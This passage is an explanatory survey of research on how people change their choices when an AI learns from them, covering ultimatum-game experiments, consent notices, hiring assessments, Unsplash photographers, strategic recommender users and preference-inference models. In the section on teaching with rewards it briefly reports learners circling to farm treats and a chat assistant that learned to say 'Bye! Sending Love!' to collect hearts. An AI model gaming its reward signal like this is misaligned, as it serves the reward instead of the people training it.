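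Developers would benefit from knowing whether people refuse without thinking or refuse in order to teach the AI. People who refuse without thinking might change their minds after learning what the AI will do with their refusals. The same explanation would give people who are deliberately teaching the AI a better idea of how to get the result they want, and could make the shift in their choices larger.

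### Consent without reading

Most services tell people about AI training in a notice, which many users click through. Treiman and colleagues studied such notices in *Opting In?*, again using the ultimatum game. They consider three ways asking for consent could affect the data. The people who agree may differ from those who decline, merely knowing about the training may change what people do, or the change in behavior may depend on whether people read how the AI will use the data.

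The first experiment varied whether participants could opt into the training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, but most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who didn't know about any training, while those who read it rejected unfair offers more often.

Knowing that an AI is learning therefore does not seem to be enough to produce the shift. The earlier results are less likely to have come from a general feeling of being watched, since the people who skipped the information also knew that a machine would learn from them. This finding is weaker evidence against a demand effect, because people who read about an AI for future participants have a better idea of what the researchers are studying than people who read nothing.

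The participants also decided for themselves whether to read the notice, which creates a selection problem. Conscientious people may be more likely both to read a notice and to turn down an unfair split. If so, readers would refuse more low offers than non-readers even if the notice had no effect.

The next table uses invented figures to show how researchers could tell the two possibilities apart. In both columns, 30% of the people who can read the information do so. The readers refuse 60% of unfair offers, and the others refuse 45%.

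| Share of unfair offers refused | Reading causes the difference | Selection causes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| People who read | 60% | 60% |
| People who could read but did not | 45% | 45% |
| Everyone who could read | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| People who heard nothing about training | 45% | 49.5% |

The two columns differ only in the last row. If selection is the whole explanation, the group that heard nothing contains the same share of conscientious people, who refuse 60% of unfair offers there too. The people who did not read should then refuse slightly fewer offers than that group. If reading is the cause, the two groups should behave alike, as they did in the experiment. This favours an effect of reading, but only slightly, because the difference that selection predicts is small. With 150 people in each group and a standard deviation of 35 percentage points between individuals, chance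 alone would typically produce a difference of about 4 points, almost as large as the 4.5 points in the table.

A better comparison is between everyone who had the option to read, whether or not they used it, and people who didn't have the option but were otherwise in the same situation. Chance determines who is in which group, so conscientious people should be about equally common in both. If reading causes the difference in the example, the groups differ by 4.5 points. Since only 30% of people with the option read, the average effect on readers is 4.5 / 0.3 = 15 points, provided that offering the information doesn't affect those who don't read it.

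In the second experiment, the researchers varied how much information participants received. Participants given detailed disclosures spent about as long reading as those given brief ones, and their behaviour changed by a similar amount. People given the longer text probably skimmed it or stopped early, so the experiment leaves open whether they would have changed their behaviour more if they had understood more about the training. It is also possible that a sentence or two is enough, because participants only need to know that an AI will learn to play against other people.

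### The difficulty for disclosure rules

Privacy rules increasingly require organisations to disclose AI training and obtain explicit consent, so that people can decide what happens to their data. If the 2026 results hold more widely, users who read and understand the notice give more meaningful consent, but their choices may no longer show what they would have done otherwise. When users ignore the notice, the company gets data close to their baseline behaviour, but their consent means little because they don't know what they agreed to.

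A company's dataset will include both readers and non-readers of the notice. Suppose again that readers refuse 60% of unfair offers and non-readers 45%, and that reading causes the difference. If a clearer notice raises the share of readers from 10% to 50%, the overall refusal rate rises from 46.5% to 52.5%. A company that did not know about the clearer notice could conclude that its users had become less tolerant of low offers, even though nobody's baseline preference had changed.

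Recording who opened the notice would help the company see the problem, but simply comparing readers with non-readers would mix the effect of reading with other differences between the two groups. Asking for consent afterwards would avoid the shift in the first round of data, but the people who agreed might differ from those who declined, and everyone would know about the training the next time. Asking afterwards can also conflict with laws such as the European Union's data-protection rules, which generally require companies to tell people how they will use personal data when they collect it from them.

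*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) found that users systematically bid too much for labels that disclosed privacy practices, which suggests that they wanted the information. Yet the threat of a privacy leak did not affect how they later bargained with algorithms. This may be because a leak gives people no reason to bargain differently, whereas training lets them influence what the machine will do.

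### When an AI assesses people

People also change their behaviour when an AI will judge them, for instance when they apply for a job. Researchers have tested more directly in this setting whether people's beliefs about the AI cause the change. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025, *AI assessment changes human behavior*) found that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI to assess them.

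In one of the studies, researchers randomly assigned 1,485 people to describe how they approach tasks for an AI assessor, for a human assessor or with no mention of assessment. The last group came close to showing baseline behaviour. Among the 1,138 people who returned for a second session, first-session scores for analytical thinking averaged 5.85 out of 7 with an AI assessor, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.42 with no mention of assessment. Compared with no mention, the AI assessor raised the average by 0.43 points and the human assessor by 0.18, so about two fifths of the increase under AI assessment also occurred under human assessment.

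The ultimatum-game experiments lack a similar comparison. Their control groups heard nothing about training, so it is unclear how much the shift depends on the learner being a machine. A group told that its answers would teach a human beginner could settle this. If those participants refused as many low offers as people training an AI, the shift would come from teaching in general.

The change in self-descriptions could affect who gets a job. The researchers calculated that if an employer accepted only people with an analytical score above 6, 27% of participants would pass only if an AI, rather than a human, assessed them. Some of them may have crossed the threshold by chance, since people's answers to the same questions vary from week to week, but the averages show that the change was not just random variation.

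In a test of the cause, people applying for a place in a research pool ranked eight of their attributes, four analytical and four intuitive. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if all four come first and 26 if they all come last. In a study of 2,321 people, the median sum was 18 for those who expected an algorithm to assess them and 20 for those who expected a person. A third group also expected an algorithm, but first had to write down why their beliefs about what it was good at might be wrong. Their median was 20, the same as with a human assessor.

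In a follow-up with 2,370 people, participants read that it was a misjudgment to think algorithms focus only on analytical attributes, and then had to explain why an algorithm might be able to consider emotions and intuition. They ranked their analytical attributes even lower than people with a human assessor did, with medians of 21 and 20. This could partly be a demand effect, since the instructions hinted at how to answer. The earlier study's instructions were less suggestive because they did not mention emotions or intuition. Both results suggest that what people believe about an AI matters more than the fact that it is judging them.

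Job applicants probably have a different motive from people in the ultimatum game, since they have an obvious interest in pleasing the assessor. But the same method would work for studying how people train an AI. Researchers could tell some trainers that the AI will learn to offer the least that people accept, and tell others that it will learn what people consider fair. If refusals differed between the two groups, that would show that the shift depends on what people think they are teaching.

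The assessment studies also show that people may change their behaviour for an AI even when they haven't been told about one. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had played a recruitment company's assessment games. The company had not said who or what assessed them, but the applicants tended to suspect an algorithm, averaging 4.69 on a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm). Applicants who suspected an algorithm more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more, although the relationship was weak (r = 0.12).

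Disclosure could therefore make things better or worse. The European Union's AI Act requires the providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to explain what their systems can and cannot do. If this information reached applicants, it could correct a false belief that the AI rewards analytical people, but it could also help them work out more precisely which traits to fake.

### Photographers on Unsplash

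Photographers on Unsplash, unlike the participants in these experiments, could stop contributing. In August 2020, the site released a dataset of 25,000 pictures that anyone could use to train commercial AI. Peukert and colleagues compared contributors whose work was in the dataset with those whose work was not.

The pictures had to show nature and to be among those that Unsplash's editors had already selected as especially good. Because this choice was not random, the researchers compared how each group's behaviour changed after the release. For example, suppose both groups uploaded ten pictures a month before the release, and afterwards the unaffected photographers uploaded five and the affected ones three. The release would then have reduced uploads by 40%, from the expected five to three. This assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the release. *How AI could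 discourage the creativity it depends on*, an account by Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works, reports that the groups had behaved similarly beforehand, which makes this assumption more plausible.

The actual estimate was also about 40% fewer new uploads per month among photographers who stayed active, and affected photographers were more likely to leave the site. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs. Contributors with several pictures in the dataset reduced their uploads almost twice as much as those with only one.

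Nobody asked the photographers for their reasons, but economic self-interest fits the pattern well. Esade reports that affected photographers were three times as likely to join the site's paid service, which does not allow AI training on its images. They were very unlikely to be trying to teach the AI, because Unsplash had already fixed the dataset's contents in June 2020. Withholding a new picture could protect it from future use or express anger about the release, but it could not change what an AI would learn from the pictures already in the dataset.

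The effect grew after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available, perhaps because the photographers began to see AI as a threat to their income. But the generators could also have discouraged nature photographers more than others, whether or not their work was in the dataset. The researchers also followed a subsample of the photographers on Instagram and found no matching change there, which helps to rule out a general loss of interest in photography.

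The data declined in quality as well as quantity. The 2025 version of the study estimates that the variety of uploaded images fell by about 5% relative to the existing stock, and that affected users' new pictures were about 30% less novel. Esade's 2026 account of the research reports that variety fell by around 4% over three years and repetition rose by 2.5%. By extrapolation, the researchers estimate that opening the whole catalogue to commercial AI would have halved the supply of new images.

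The training shift changes the answers that the AI receives in the ultimatum game, but on Unsplash much of the shift consists of pictures that are never uploaded. A developer could give more weight to the pictures that professionals still upload, but that would help only if the professionals who stayed took the same kinds of pictures as those who left.

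## How users act to shape their later recommendations

Users of a music or video service can withhold their data altogether by leaving the service, just as a photographer can by no longer uploading pictures. Of the 34 people Li and colleagues interviewed, 12 had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or missed their interests. People who want to keep using a service can influence what it shows them by choosing what to play, skip and like with the next recommendations in mind.

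### A model of naive and strategic users

Cen and colleagues describe the difference between naive and strategic users with a simple model. At step *t*, the service recommends an item Z_t and the user responds with a behaviour B_t, such as watching a video to the end or skipping it. The response has a utility U(Z_t, B_t), a number for how good it is for the user at that moment. A naive user considers only this number and picks

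B_t = the behaviour B that maximises U(Z_t, B).

A strategic user thinks about all T items that the service will show. They choose a policy, which is a rule for responding to any item, that maximises the expected value of

U(Z_1, B_1) + U(Z_2, B_2) + … + U(Z_T, B_T).

Users' responses affect which items they see later, so they need a belief about how the algorithm uses past behaviour to choose new recommendations. They act on this belief even if it is wrong.

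Suppose an Instagram user values watching a cat video at 1, watching any other video at 2, and skipping a video at 0. She expects to see ten videos, and the first is about cats. She believes that if she watches it, the other nine will be about cats too, and that if she skips it, none of them will.

| What she does | First video | Next nine videos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches (naive) | 1 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 10 |
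| Skips (strategic) | 0 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 |
| Watches but does not press "like", believing that only likes count | 1 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 19 |

The naive user watches the cat video because 1 is more than 0, and the strategic user skips it because 18 is more than 10. As the last row shows, the strategic user would have no reason to skip it if she thought that the app learned only from likes.

A strategic user's choices can depend on what they believe about the algorithm and how long they expect to use it, while a naive user's do not. In the example, skipping benefits the user only if at least two more videos follow. Researchers can therefore look for strategic behaviour without knowing anyone's tastes, by keeping the items the same and changing what people believe about the algorithm or how long they will use it. In the model, the tenth cat video is worth as much as the first, which leaves out boredom,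 probably a common reason for such skips.

### The music-player experiment

To test these predictions, Cen and her co-authors built a music player and recruited 750 people online. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 with extreme results, which left 657.

The experiment had a 3-by-2 design. Half of the participants read that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend music to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what music people in general like. For the first five-minute session, the researchers asked everyone to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest got no new information. The player chose songs at random regardless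 of what participants did, so the groups differed only in their instructions.

Participants who had read that likes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those who had read that listening time mattered. The table shows the effect of each instruction.

| Instruction | Songs liked or disliked | Listening time per song |
|---|---|---|
| Likes matter more (compared with no information) | 2.9 more (p < 0.001) | Average unchanged, perhaps less variation (p = 0.06) |
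| Listening time matters more (compared with no information) | 3.0 fewer (p < 0.001) | Average unchanged, perhaps more variation (p = 0.06) |
| Personal recommendations to follow (compared with none) | 3.6 more (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p = 0.006), with less variation (p < 0.001) |

Someone who uses listening time to show a recommender what they like would stay longer with songs they want more of and leave the others sooner. Their listening times would then vary more, though the average might not change. The people who had read about listening time may have done this, but the evidence is weak, and the result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

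Those who expected recommendations went through the songs quickly. They skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and clicked other buttons, such as "pause", more often. This fits the model, since they seem to have given up some listening in order to teach the algorithm more.

One result fits less well with the idea that people adjust their ratings to get better recommendations. If they do, learning that ratings count should most change the behaviour of those who expect recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no sign of this interaction. They suggest that participants already assumed ratings count most, and so rated more songs whenever they had something to gain. Another possibility is that participants who expected no recommendations wanted to help the study learn what people like, much as people in the ultimatum game taught an AI that only strangers would face. Even these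 participants knew that someone was learning from them, so no group showed baseline behaviour. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to a reason to teach, not the whole training shift.

Cen and colleagues think a demand effect, in which participants do what they guess the researchers want, is not enough to explain the results. Each participant saw only one description of the study, and nobody read that the researchers were counting clicks on "pause". People who had read about listening time gave fewer ratings, although their instructions did not mention ratings. Expecting recommendations led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips and older participants to make 1.3 more, and it is hard to see why a hint from the researchers would cause this age difference.

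These arguments make it less likely that a demand effect explains the whole result, but it may still explain part of it. Someone who reads that listening time now counts for more can infer that ratings count for less. Participants who expected recommendations also read that they would be testing an algorithm and giving feedback on it, which they may have taken as a request for more effort. The age comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers had planned to divide participants at 25 but moved the line to 35 after finding only 72 people under 25. Expecting recommendations added 4.7 ratings among people who use music recommendations more than once a week, compared with 1.5 among the others (p = 0.03 for the difference). This is better evidence of strategic behaviour, because frequent users have more to gain from recommendations that match their taste.

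### What people say they do

The experiment measured average effects, so it cannot show how many people act strategically. Afterwards, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% described clearly strategic behaviour on real platforms, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear.

The 47% is a rough figure. The question gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have encouraged people to report some. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten sessions, and the reported standard deviation of 19 percentage points suggests that its classifications varied a lot. The answers themselves are more informative. Several people wanted more punk or rock, so they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they disliked. Others keep several YouTube accounts, or open a private browser window before clicking on something that might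 affect their recommendations.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of 100 American TikTok users. Nearly 60% said they did something to curate their feeds, and about 30% said they would behave differently if TikTok had a private mode that did not affect recommendations. Some of that 30% wanted to watch things without filling their feed with more of the same, while others wanted to watch things they found embarrassing. People who are embarrassed by what they watch have a reason to hide their tastes even from a service that gives them perfect recommendations.

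### When strategic behaviour misleads a platform

In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) argue that strategic behaviour can help the service as well as the user. One of their examples is a film service that recognises three types of user: those who watch only horror, only comedies, or anything. Suppose it has ten films of each kind, and a user enjoys eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she enjoys, the service treats her as someone who watches anything, so half of her recommendations are comedies and she enjoys only 50% of what she sees. If she ignores the two comedies, the service treats her as a horror fan and she enjoys 80%. A service that earns money from clicks also gains.

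Her past clicks can mislead the service when it wants to change its algorithm. Suppose it considers showing everyone an equal mix of horror and comedy. She has clicked on 80% of the horror films and none of the comedies, so the service expects her to click on 40% of the mix. But she would click on 50%, because she would no longer gain anything by ignoring comedies she enjoys.

The error can even lead a service to predict fewer clicks when a change would increase them. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry consider a service that plans to show toxic films less often. If these include most of the horror films a user clicks on, the service would predict from her record that she will click less. But she may switch to the comedies she had been ignoring, and if the new algorithm also removes the comedies she dislikes, she may click more than before. They prove that such errors can occur even when the service can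 model behaviour in great detail and changes its algorithm only slightly. With naive users, the same model would give accurate forecasts. The proofs don't establish how often ordinary changes to an algorithm cause these errors.

A more detailed model can also leave both the user and the service worse off. In the film example, the service might add a fourth type that matches the user's clicks more closely than "horror only" does, but recommend films she dislikes to that type. Ignoring comedies would then no longer get her the recommendations she wants, and she would have to distort her behaviour further.

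A company might instead use a signal that users don't know about, such as how fast they scroll. This works until users find out and scroll differently, and they may also trust the company less.

### Why people with minority tastes exaggerate them

Strategic users also affect each other. Haupt and colleagues model a service that first shows new users a variety of content and then decides what to recommend. The service has no selfish aims, and users know exactly how it decides.

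An invented example shows why someone with a minority taste might exaggerate it. During a trial period, a music service offers a listener ten hits and ten folk songs. Afterwards, it plays folk to anyone who played more folk songs than hits, and dance music to everyone else. A folk fan who dislikes dance music enjoys nine of the hits and nine of the folk songs. If she plays all 18, the two counts are tied and the service gives her dance music. To get folk, she can skip a hit she enjoys or sit through the one folk song she dislikes. Either is a minor annoyance compared with months of the wrong music.

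If many folk fans do this, the service learns that folk fans play few hits, and it becomes more likely to classify someone who plays several hits as a dance fan. The next folk fan then has to skip more hits. Haupt and colleagues prove that, in a population with two types of user, each member of a group that distorts its behaviour would be at least as well off if the whole group behaved naively. But no member can bring this about alone, because the service learns from the whole group.

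In their numerical example, the majority watches exactly what it likes. The minority watches everything in its niche, including items it dislikes, and avoids mainstream content that it would mostly enjoy. Under the example's rule, avoiding everything outside the niche is enough to get niche recommendations, so users gain nothing by also watching niche items they dislike. Real users can't be as sure of the rule, which may be why some do both. One TikTok user in the survey was careful to watch videos from the "correct" category to the end, even when they weren't interesting.

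*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a service that simplifies its estimates of people's tastes. Even if everyone behaves honestly, the service can identify every majority user's favourite item and still recommend popular items to minority users who don't like them, because its estimates capture too little about the minority's tastes. Majority users can sometimes correct this by rating niche items more highly than they otherwise would, which improves the minority's recommendations without worsening the majority's.

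### Bad data or useful communication?

A strategic skip can accurately signal what a user wants recommended in future, even though it is misleading evidence about the skipped video. The user in the cat example wants fewer cat videos than she would get by watching, so a service that shows her fewer after the skip is doing what she wants. The service makes a mistake if it concludes that she dislikes cats and applies this conclusion elsewhere, for instance to choose her advertisements or to test a new algorithm.

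Feedback that users give to shape their recommendations is hard to interpret because people use the same signal to mean different things. A thumbs-up may mean that someone enjoys a song, or that they dislike it but want more from the genre. One participant in the music study reported clicking "like" and "dislike" on YouTube videos almost at random to keep the recommendations varied.

Users also have to guess what the service will infer from their behaviour. Haupt and colleagues asked TikTok users which of several videos they would watch to get more sport recommended, and most chose videos about cutting beards or losing weight. More than half based their choices on ideas about what men and women typically watch. If TikTok's algorithm does not make the same connections, watching these videos will not bring users more sport, and the data will suggest an interest in beards that they may not have.

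Some people try to shape their feed through their behaviour even when a button is available. In the interviews by Li and colleagues, 21 people had marked posts as "Not interested", and 20 had ignored or swiped past posts to influence their feed. Swiping was quicker, and some preferred it because it was milder. One woman worried that if many people marked a post as "Not interested", it might not reach those who needed it. Others had found the button weak or slow and had to press it several times before they saw fewer similar posts. Three people had turned personalisation off, but all turned it back on because the feed became much less relevant.

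When users choose items to shape their later recommendations, their choices contain real information about what they want from the service, which would be lost if the choices were treated as noise. But taking these choices at face value confuses what users want to see more of with what they enjoy.

### Controls that let users say what they want

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry suggest making strategic behaviour unnecessary. They call an algorithm trustworthy if users do at least as well by behaving naively as by acting strategically, and if naive users also get some minimum benefit. The second condition is needed because a service that recommended only terrible videos would also give people no reason to be strategic. The researchers propose letting users choose between several algorithms and easily give feedback that the service acts on.

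Haupt and colleagues propose an "automatic incognito mode", in which the service promises to ignore plays of content that nearly everyone likes. A folk fan could then listen to hits without risking her folk recommendations. But the service would have less evidence of her tastes and might recommend the wrong music more often. Spotify's option to exclude a track is similar, but listeners have to use it song by song.

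More recent systems accept requests in ordinary language. *SteerEval* (2026) lists reasons for making such requests, including correcting mistakes, getting more variety and pursuing long-term goals. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a way to use these requests in a conventional recommender system. The software predicts how well each item fits the user's request and adds this prediction to the weighted signals that determine the ranking, such as the chance of a click. A request can also change which items the system selects for ranking. The designers still have to decide how much weight to give the request relative to the user's behaviour.

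The largest test so far comes from Meta. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Instagram's "Your Algorithm" feature. A language model suggests interests based on a user's recent activity, and the system checks each one against what the user has watched. Users see a list of these interests in plain words, such as "painting" or "reality TV", and can add or remove entries. The system gives these changes priority over anything it infers later.

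In one review, 393 users judged about 88.5% of their listed interests accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from things they had viewed without any personal interest, and 29% had been temporary. The review shows how often the system wrongly infers an interest from viewing. It is less suited to finding interests the system has missed, because an interest that someone has hidden by skipping videos may never appear on the list unless they notice it is missing and add it.

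Adding an interest clearly changes what users see. On average, users received a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they had just added, though many would have seen one anyway. When Meta turned off the features that respond to added interests for a random group of users, a slightly narrower measure of this share fell by 33.5 percentage points. Removing an interest is harder to enforce. In a separate experiment, unwanted topics reappeared 11.8% less often with an improved filter than with the existing one, but some still got through.

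Users who had added at least one interest liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched an added interest, compared with 9.90% of the others. But they watched the matching videos for 10% less time and skipped them slightly more often. These comparisons were not randomised, and the two sets of videos may differ in other ways, such as length. The results are still a problem for a company that uses watching time to measure what people want, because it would conclude that users want the videos they asked for slightly less than the others. Likes are not a neutral measure either, because someone who has just asked for painting videos may press "like" to make sure the request gets through.

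Guo and colleagues did not test whether the feature makes people act less strategically, and there is little other evidence. In principle, a direct request lets users influence what comes next without giving up anything they enjoy, as Haupt and colleagues point out for explicit feedback in general. The Instagram user in the earlier example could watch the cat video, ask for other topics and get the full 19 points. This works only if her request outweighs what the app learns from her watching. Instagram still learns from people's reactions to videos, so users can also influence their recommendations by skipping. A user who doesn't know whether requests or skips count more has a reason to use both.

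The music-player experiment weakly suggests that clear controls could help. Listening times varied less among people who had read that ratings mattered, perhaps because they no longer felt the need to send signals by skipping or lingering, but the difference was not statistically significant. A visible list of interests might also have the opposite effect, by reminding people that the app learns from everything they watch. In the ultimatum game, the people whose behavior shifted were those who had read how an AI would use their choices. Meta already switches parts of its system on and off for random groups of users, so it could test the list's effect by comparing how often people in each group skip videos about topics they say they enjoy.

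## Inferring preferences from choices that were meant to teach

When someone skips a cat video, the service has to estimate how much the skip reflects dislike and how much it was meant to change future recommendations. This problem is easier to study in the ultimatum game, because researchers know how much money each choice costs the responder. A short formula for the responder's decision shows which choices can separate the two motives.

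### Two people with the same answers

Suppose a responder can receive x dollars out of a total of P. If x is less than half, the proposer gets P − 2x more than she does. To her, accepting is worth

x − α(P − 2x),

where α measures how much she dislikes getting less than the other player. With α = 0.6, each dollar of the gap bothers her as much as losing 60 cents. The formula comes from a model of fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, so it is normally worth 0. But if she wants to teach an AI to make better offers, refusing has an extra value, v. She accepts when x − α(P − 2x) is greater than v, which means that she accepts any offer above

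x* = (v + αP) / (1 + 2α).

Ana and Ben are two invented responders. Ana teaches and Ben doesn't, but Ben has a stronger dislike of getting less.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of getting less (α) | 0.6 | 0.875 |
| Value of teaching by refusing (v) | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold out of $10 while an AI is learning | $3.18 | $3.18 |
| Threshold out of $10 at baseline | $2.73 | $3.18 |
| Value of accepting $3 out of $10 at baseline | 0.60 | −0.50 |
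| Threshold out of $20 while an AI is learning | $5.91 | $6.36 |

While an AI is learning, both people refuse $3 and accept $4. Their answers would still match if the offers came in single cents and the game lasted a thousand rounds. Any α and v that satisfy v = 3.18 − 3.64α produce this threshold, including α = 0 and v = 3.18, which describes someone who doesn't mind inequality and refuses low offers only to teach the AI. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data perfectly and collecting more data of the same kind can't show which one is correct.

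A system that makes the exogeneity assumption sets v to 0 and concludes that α is 0.875 for both Ana and Ben, which is right only for Ben. If it later advises Ana when no AI is learning, it tells her to refuse $3, although accepting is worth 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6 by her baseline preference. Whether a system should follow that preference or the one she taught is a separate question. Assuming that everyone teaches, by setting v to 1 for both, would be no better, since the system would then advise Ben to accept $3, which is worth −0.5 to him.

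With $10 to divide, the system gives Ana bad advice only on offers between $2.73 and $3.18. The error grows when the system applies its estimate to larger sums, because the estimate counts her fixed wish to teach as a dislike that grows with the money. With $100 to divide, Ana's baseline threshold is $27.27, but the system puts it at $31.82 and advises her to refuse $30, which is worth 6 to her.

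### Why larger stakes help

Ana and Ben respond differently to an offer of $6 out of $20. For Ana, accepting is worth 6 − 0.6 × 8 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 she gains by teaching, so she accepts. For Ben, accepting is worth 6 − 0.875 × 8 = −1, so he refuses. Doubling the total doubles both the money and the inequality, but the lesson is still worth 1 to Ana, so it has less influence on her choice. Her threshold falls from 31.8% to 29.5% of the total, while Ben's stays at 31.8%.

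A researcher who knows the thresholds at both totals can work out α and v. If d is the difference between the two thresholds, then α = d / (10 − 2d). For Ana, d is 2.73, which gives α = 0.6, and putting this into the formula for x* gives v = 1.

The calculation needs precise thresholds. If a researcher put Ana's second threshold 25 cents too high, the estimate of α would rise to 0.74 and the estimate of v would fall by half, to 0.51. Whole-dollar offers can only place one of her thresholds between $3 and $4 and the other between $5 and $6, so the game would need finer steps or many more people.

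The method also assumes that v does not grow with the stakes, but a lesson about dividing $20 may well seem twice as important as one about dividing $10. If v is always a tenth of the total, Ana's threshold at $20 is (2 + 12) / 2.2 = $6.36, and she again looks exactly like Ben.

Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers at higher stakes even when they aren't teaching. If Ben's threshold fell from 31.8% to 29.5% because of the higher stakes, a researcher would wrongly conclude that he had been teaching. The researcher could also raise the stakes for a control group that isn't teaching, and attribute to teaching only the part of the change that doesn't appear in that group.

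Using a single value of v for every offer is also a simplification. In the St. Louis experiments, the amount offered affected trainers' decisions more than controls' decisions. A constant v would make every offer less attractive by the same amount, without making decisions more sensitive to the size of the offer. Trainers may have thought that refusing $1 taught a more useful lesson than refusing $4, or they may have followed their rule more consistently.

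### Showing and doing

Teaching can also make preferences easier to infer. Methods known as inverse reinforcement learning work out a person's goals from their actions, usually on the assumption that the person is just doing the task. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, studied what happens when people are showing someone else how to do it. (The lead author is Mark Ho, not the Chien-Ju Ho of the St. Louis experiments.)

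In this model, a teacher prefers the actions that make their goal clearest to an observer. To teach the idea of even numbers, for example, 2, 18 and 202 are better than 2, 2 and 2, which might suggest "the number 2". The probability that the teacher chooses an action is proportional to the observer's resulting confidence in the right answer, raised to a power *k* that measures how hard the teacher tries. Suppose one route to a goal would make an observer 80% confident and another 50%. With *k* = 1, the teacher takes the clearer route 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 62% of the time, and with *k* = 5, 91%.

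Two online experiments of about 60 people each tested this. In the first, participants moved through a grid to one of three possible goals. Some were paid a bonus for reaching the goal, and others were paid based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. On the goals where the route mattered, participants who were showing a partner took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task.

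The second experiment used tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and the participants knew which. People doing the task went straight to the goal, while people demonstrating it wandered across the safe colours and often went back over the same tiles, averaging 1.38 revisits compared with 0.10. An existing algorithm designed to learn from people doing a task learned the value of the tiles better from people demonstrating it.

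Teaching helps this algorithm but misleads a system that learns from Ana, for two reasons. First, walking over safe tiles carried no penalty, and the two groups in the experiment earned about the same. The detours were therefore among the best available routes, and an algorithm that took them at face value reached the right conclusion. Ana's refusal of $3, however, is not her best choice at baseline. Second, the people in the grid wanted their partner to know the true value of each tile, whereas Ana wants better offers and has no reason to care whether the AI has the right value for α.

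Taking a lesson at face value can also fail when teacher and learner want the same result. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked people to train virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. After each step, participants chose a response on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Most participants rewarded steps in the right direction, which makes sense as a way to tell the dog it is doing well. But a dog that wanted as many treats as possible could leave the path and come back to earn the same rewards again. Of 39 participants, 36 gave rewards that made at least one such loop worthwhile. One loop through the garden earned an average of 1.20 points, even after subtracting the punishments.

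In later experiments, the virtual learners responded to the feedback, and some did start going in circles. People could have stopped this by reducing the rewards for the early steps, but they mostly didn't. In two of the three experiments, they even gave more rewards to the reward-maximising learners. They seem to have expected the learner to understand praise as a message. The chat assistant that began to say "Bye! Sending Love!" had a similar fault, because it was trained to treat hearts as rewards to collect.

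### When it is safer to assume that people are not teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that trying to allow for teaching by assuming that everyone does it can be riskier than assuming that nobody does. They call people "literal" if they simply pursue their goal and "pedagogic" if they act to inform the learner. A literal learner assumes that people are literal, and a pedagogic learner assumes that they are pedagogic.

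In one of their examples, a robot watches someone walk and tries to infer whether the grass is off-limits. If walking on the grass is fine, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. Both use the pavement if the grass is off-limits. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the grass is equally likely to be allowed or off-limits, and then sees the person take the pavement.

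| | Robot's confidence that the grass is off-limits | Correct confidence if the person is literal | Correct confidence if the person is teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Pedagogic robot | 100% | 67% | 100% |

The literal robot's inferences are too cautious when the person is teaching, while the pedagogic robot assigns probability 1 to a conclusion that will be false a third of the time if the person is literal.

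Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff, which they write as U:

U(teaching person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(teaching person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot).

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of person it expects. The middle step holds because the teacher chooses actions that help a literal robot, so that robot does at least as well with the teacher as with someone who isn't teaching. Therefore, a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with someone who isn't teaching.

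The middle step of the proof fails for Ana if the aim is to advise her according to her baseline preference. A system that took her choices literally would find a threshold of $2.73 at baseline, infer that α is 0.6 and give her the right advice. The same system does worse when she is teaching, because it infers that α is 0.875. The proof therefore doesn't justify taking her refusals literally.

Milli and Dragan also tested the two kinds of learner on people's choices in the coloured-tile experiment. The literal learner did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. One reason is that people varied. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teachers, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task. In simulations with that mix of teachers, the pedagogic learner's accuracy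 fell to 90%, and the literal learner's hardly changed. This drop was too small to explain the results with real people, so the teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

### Choices or written instructions

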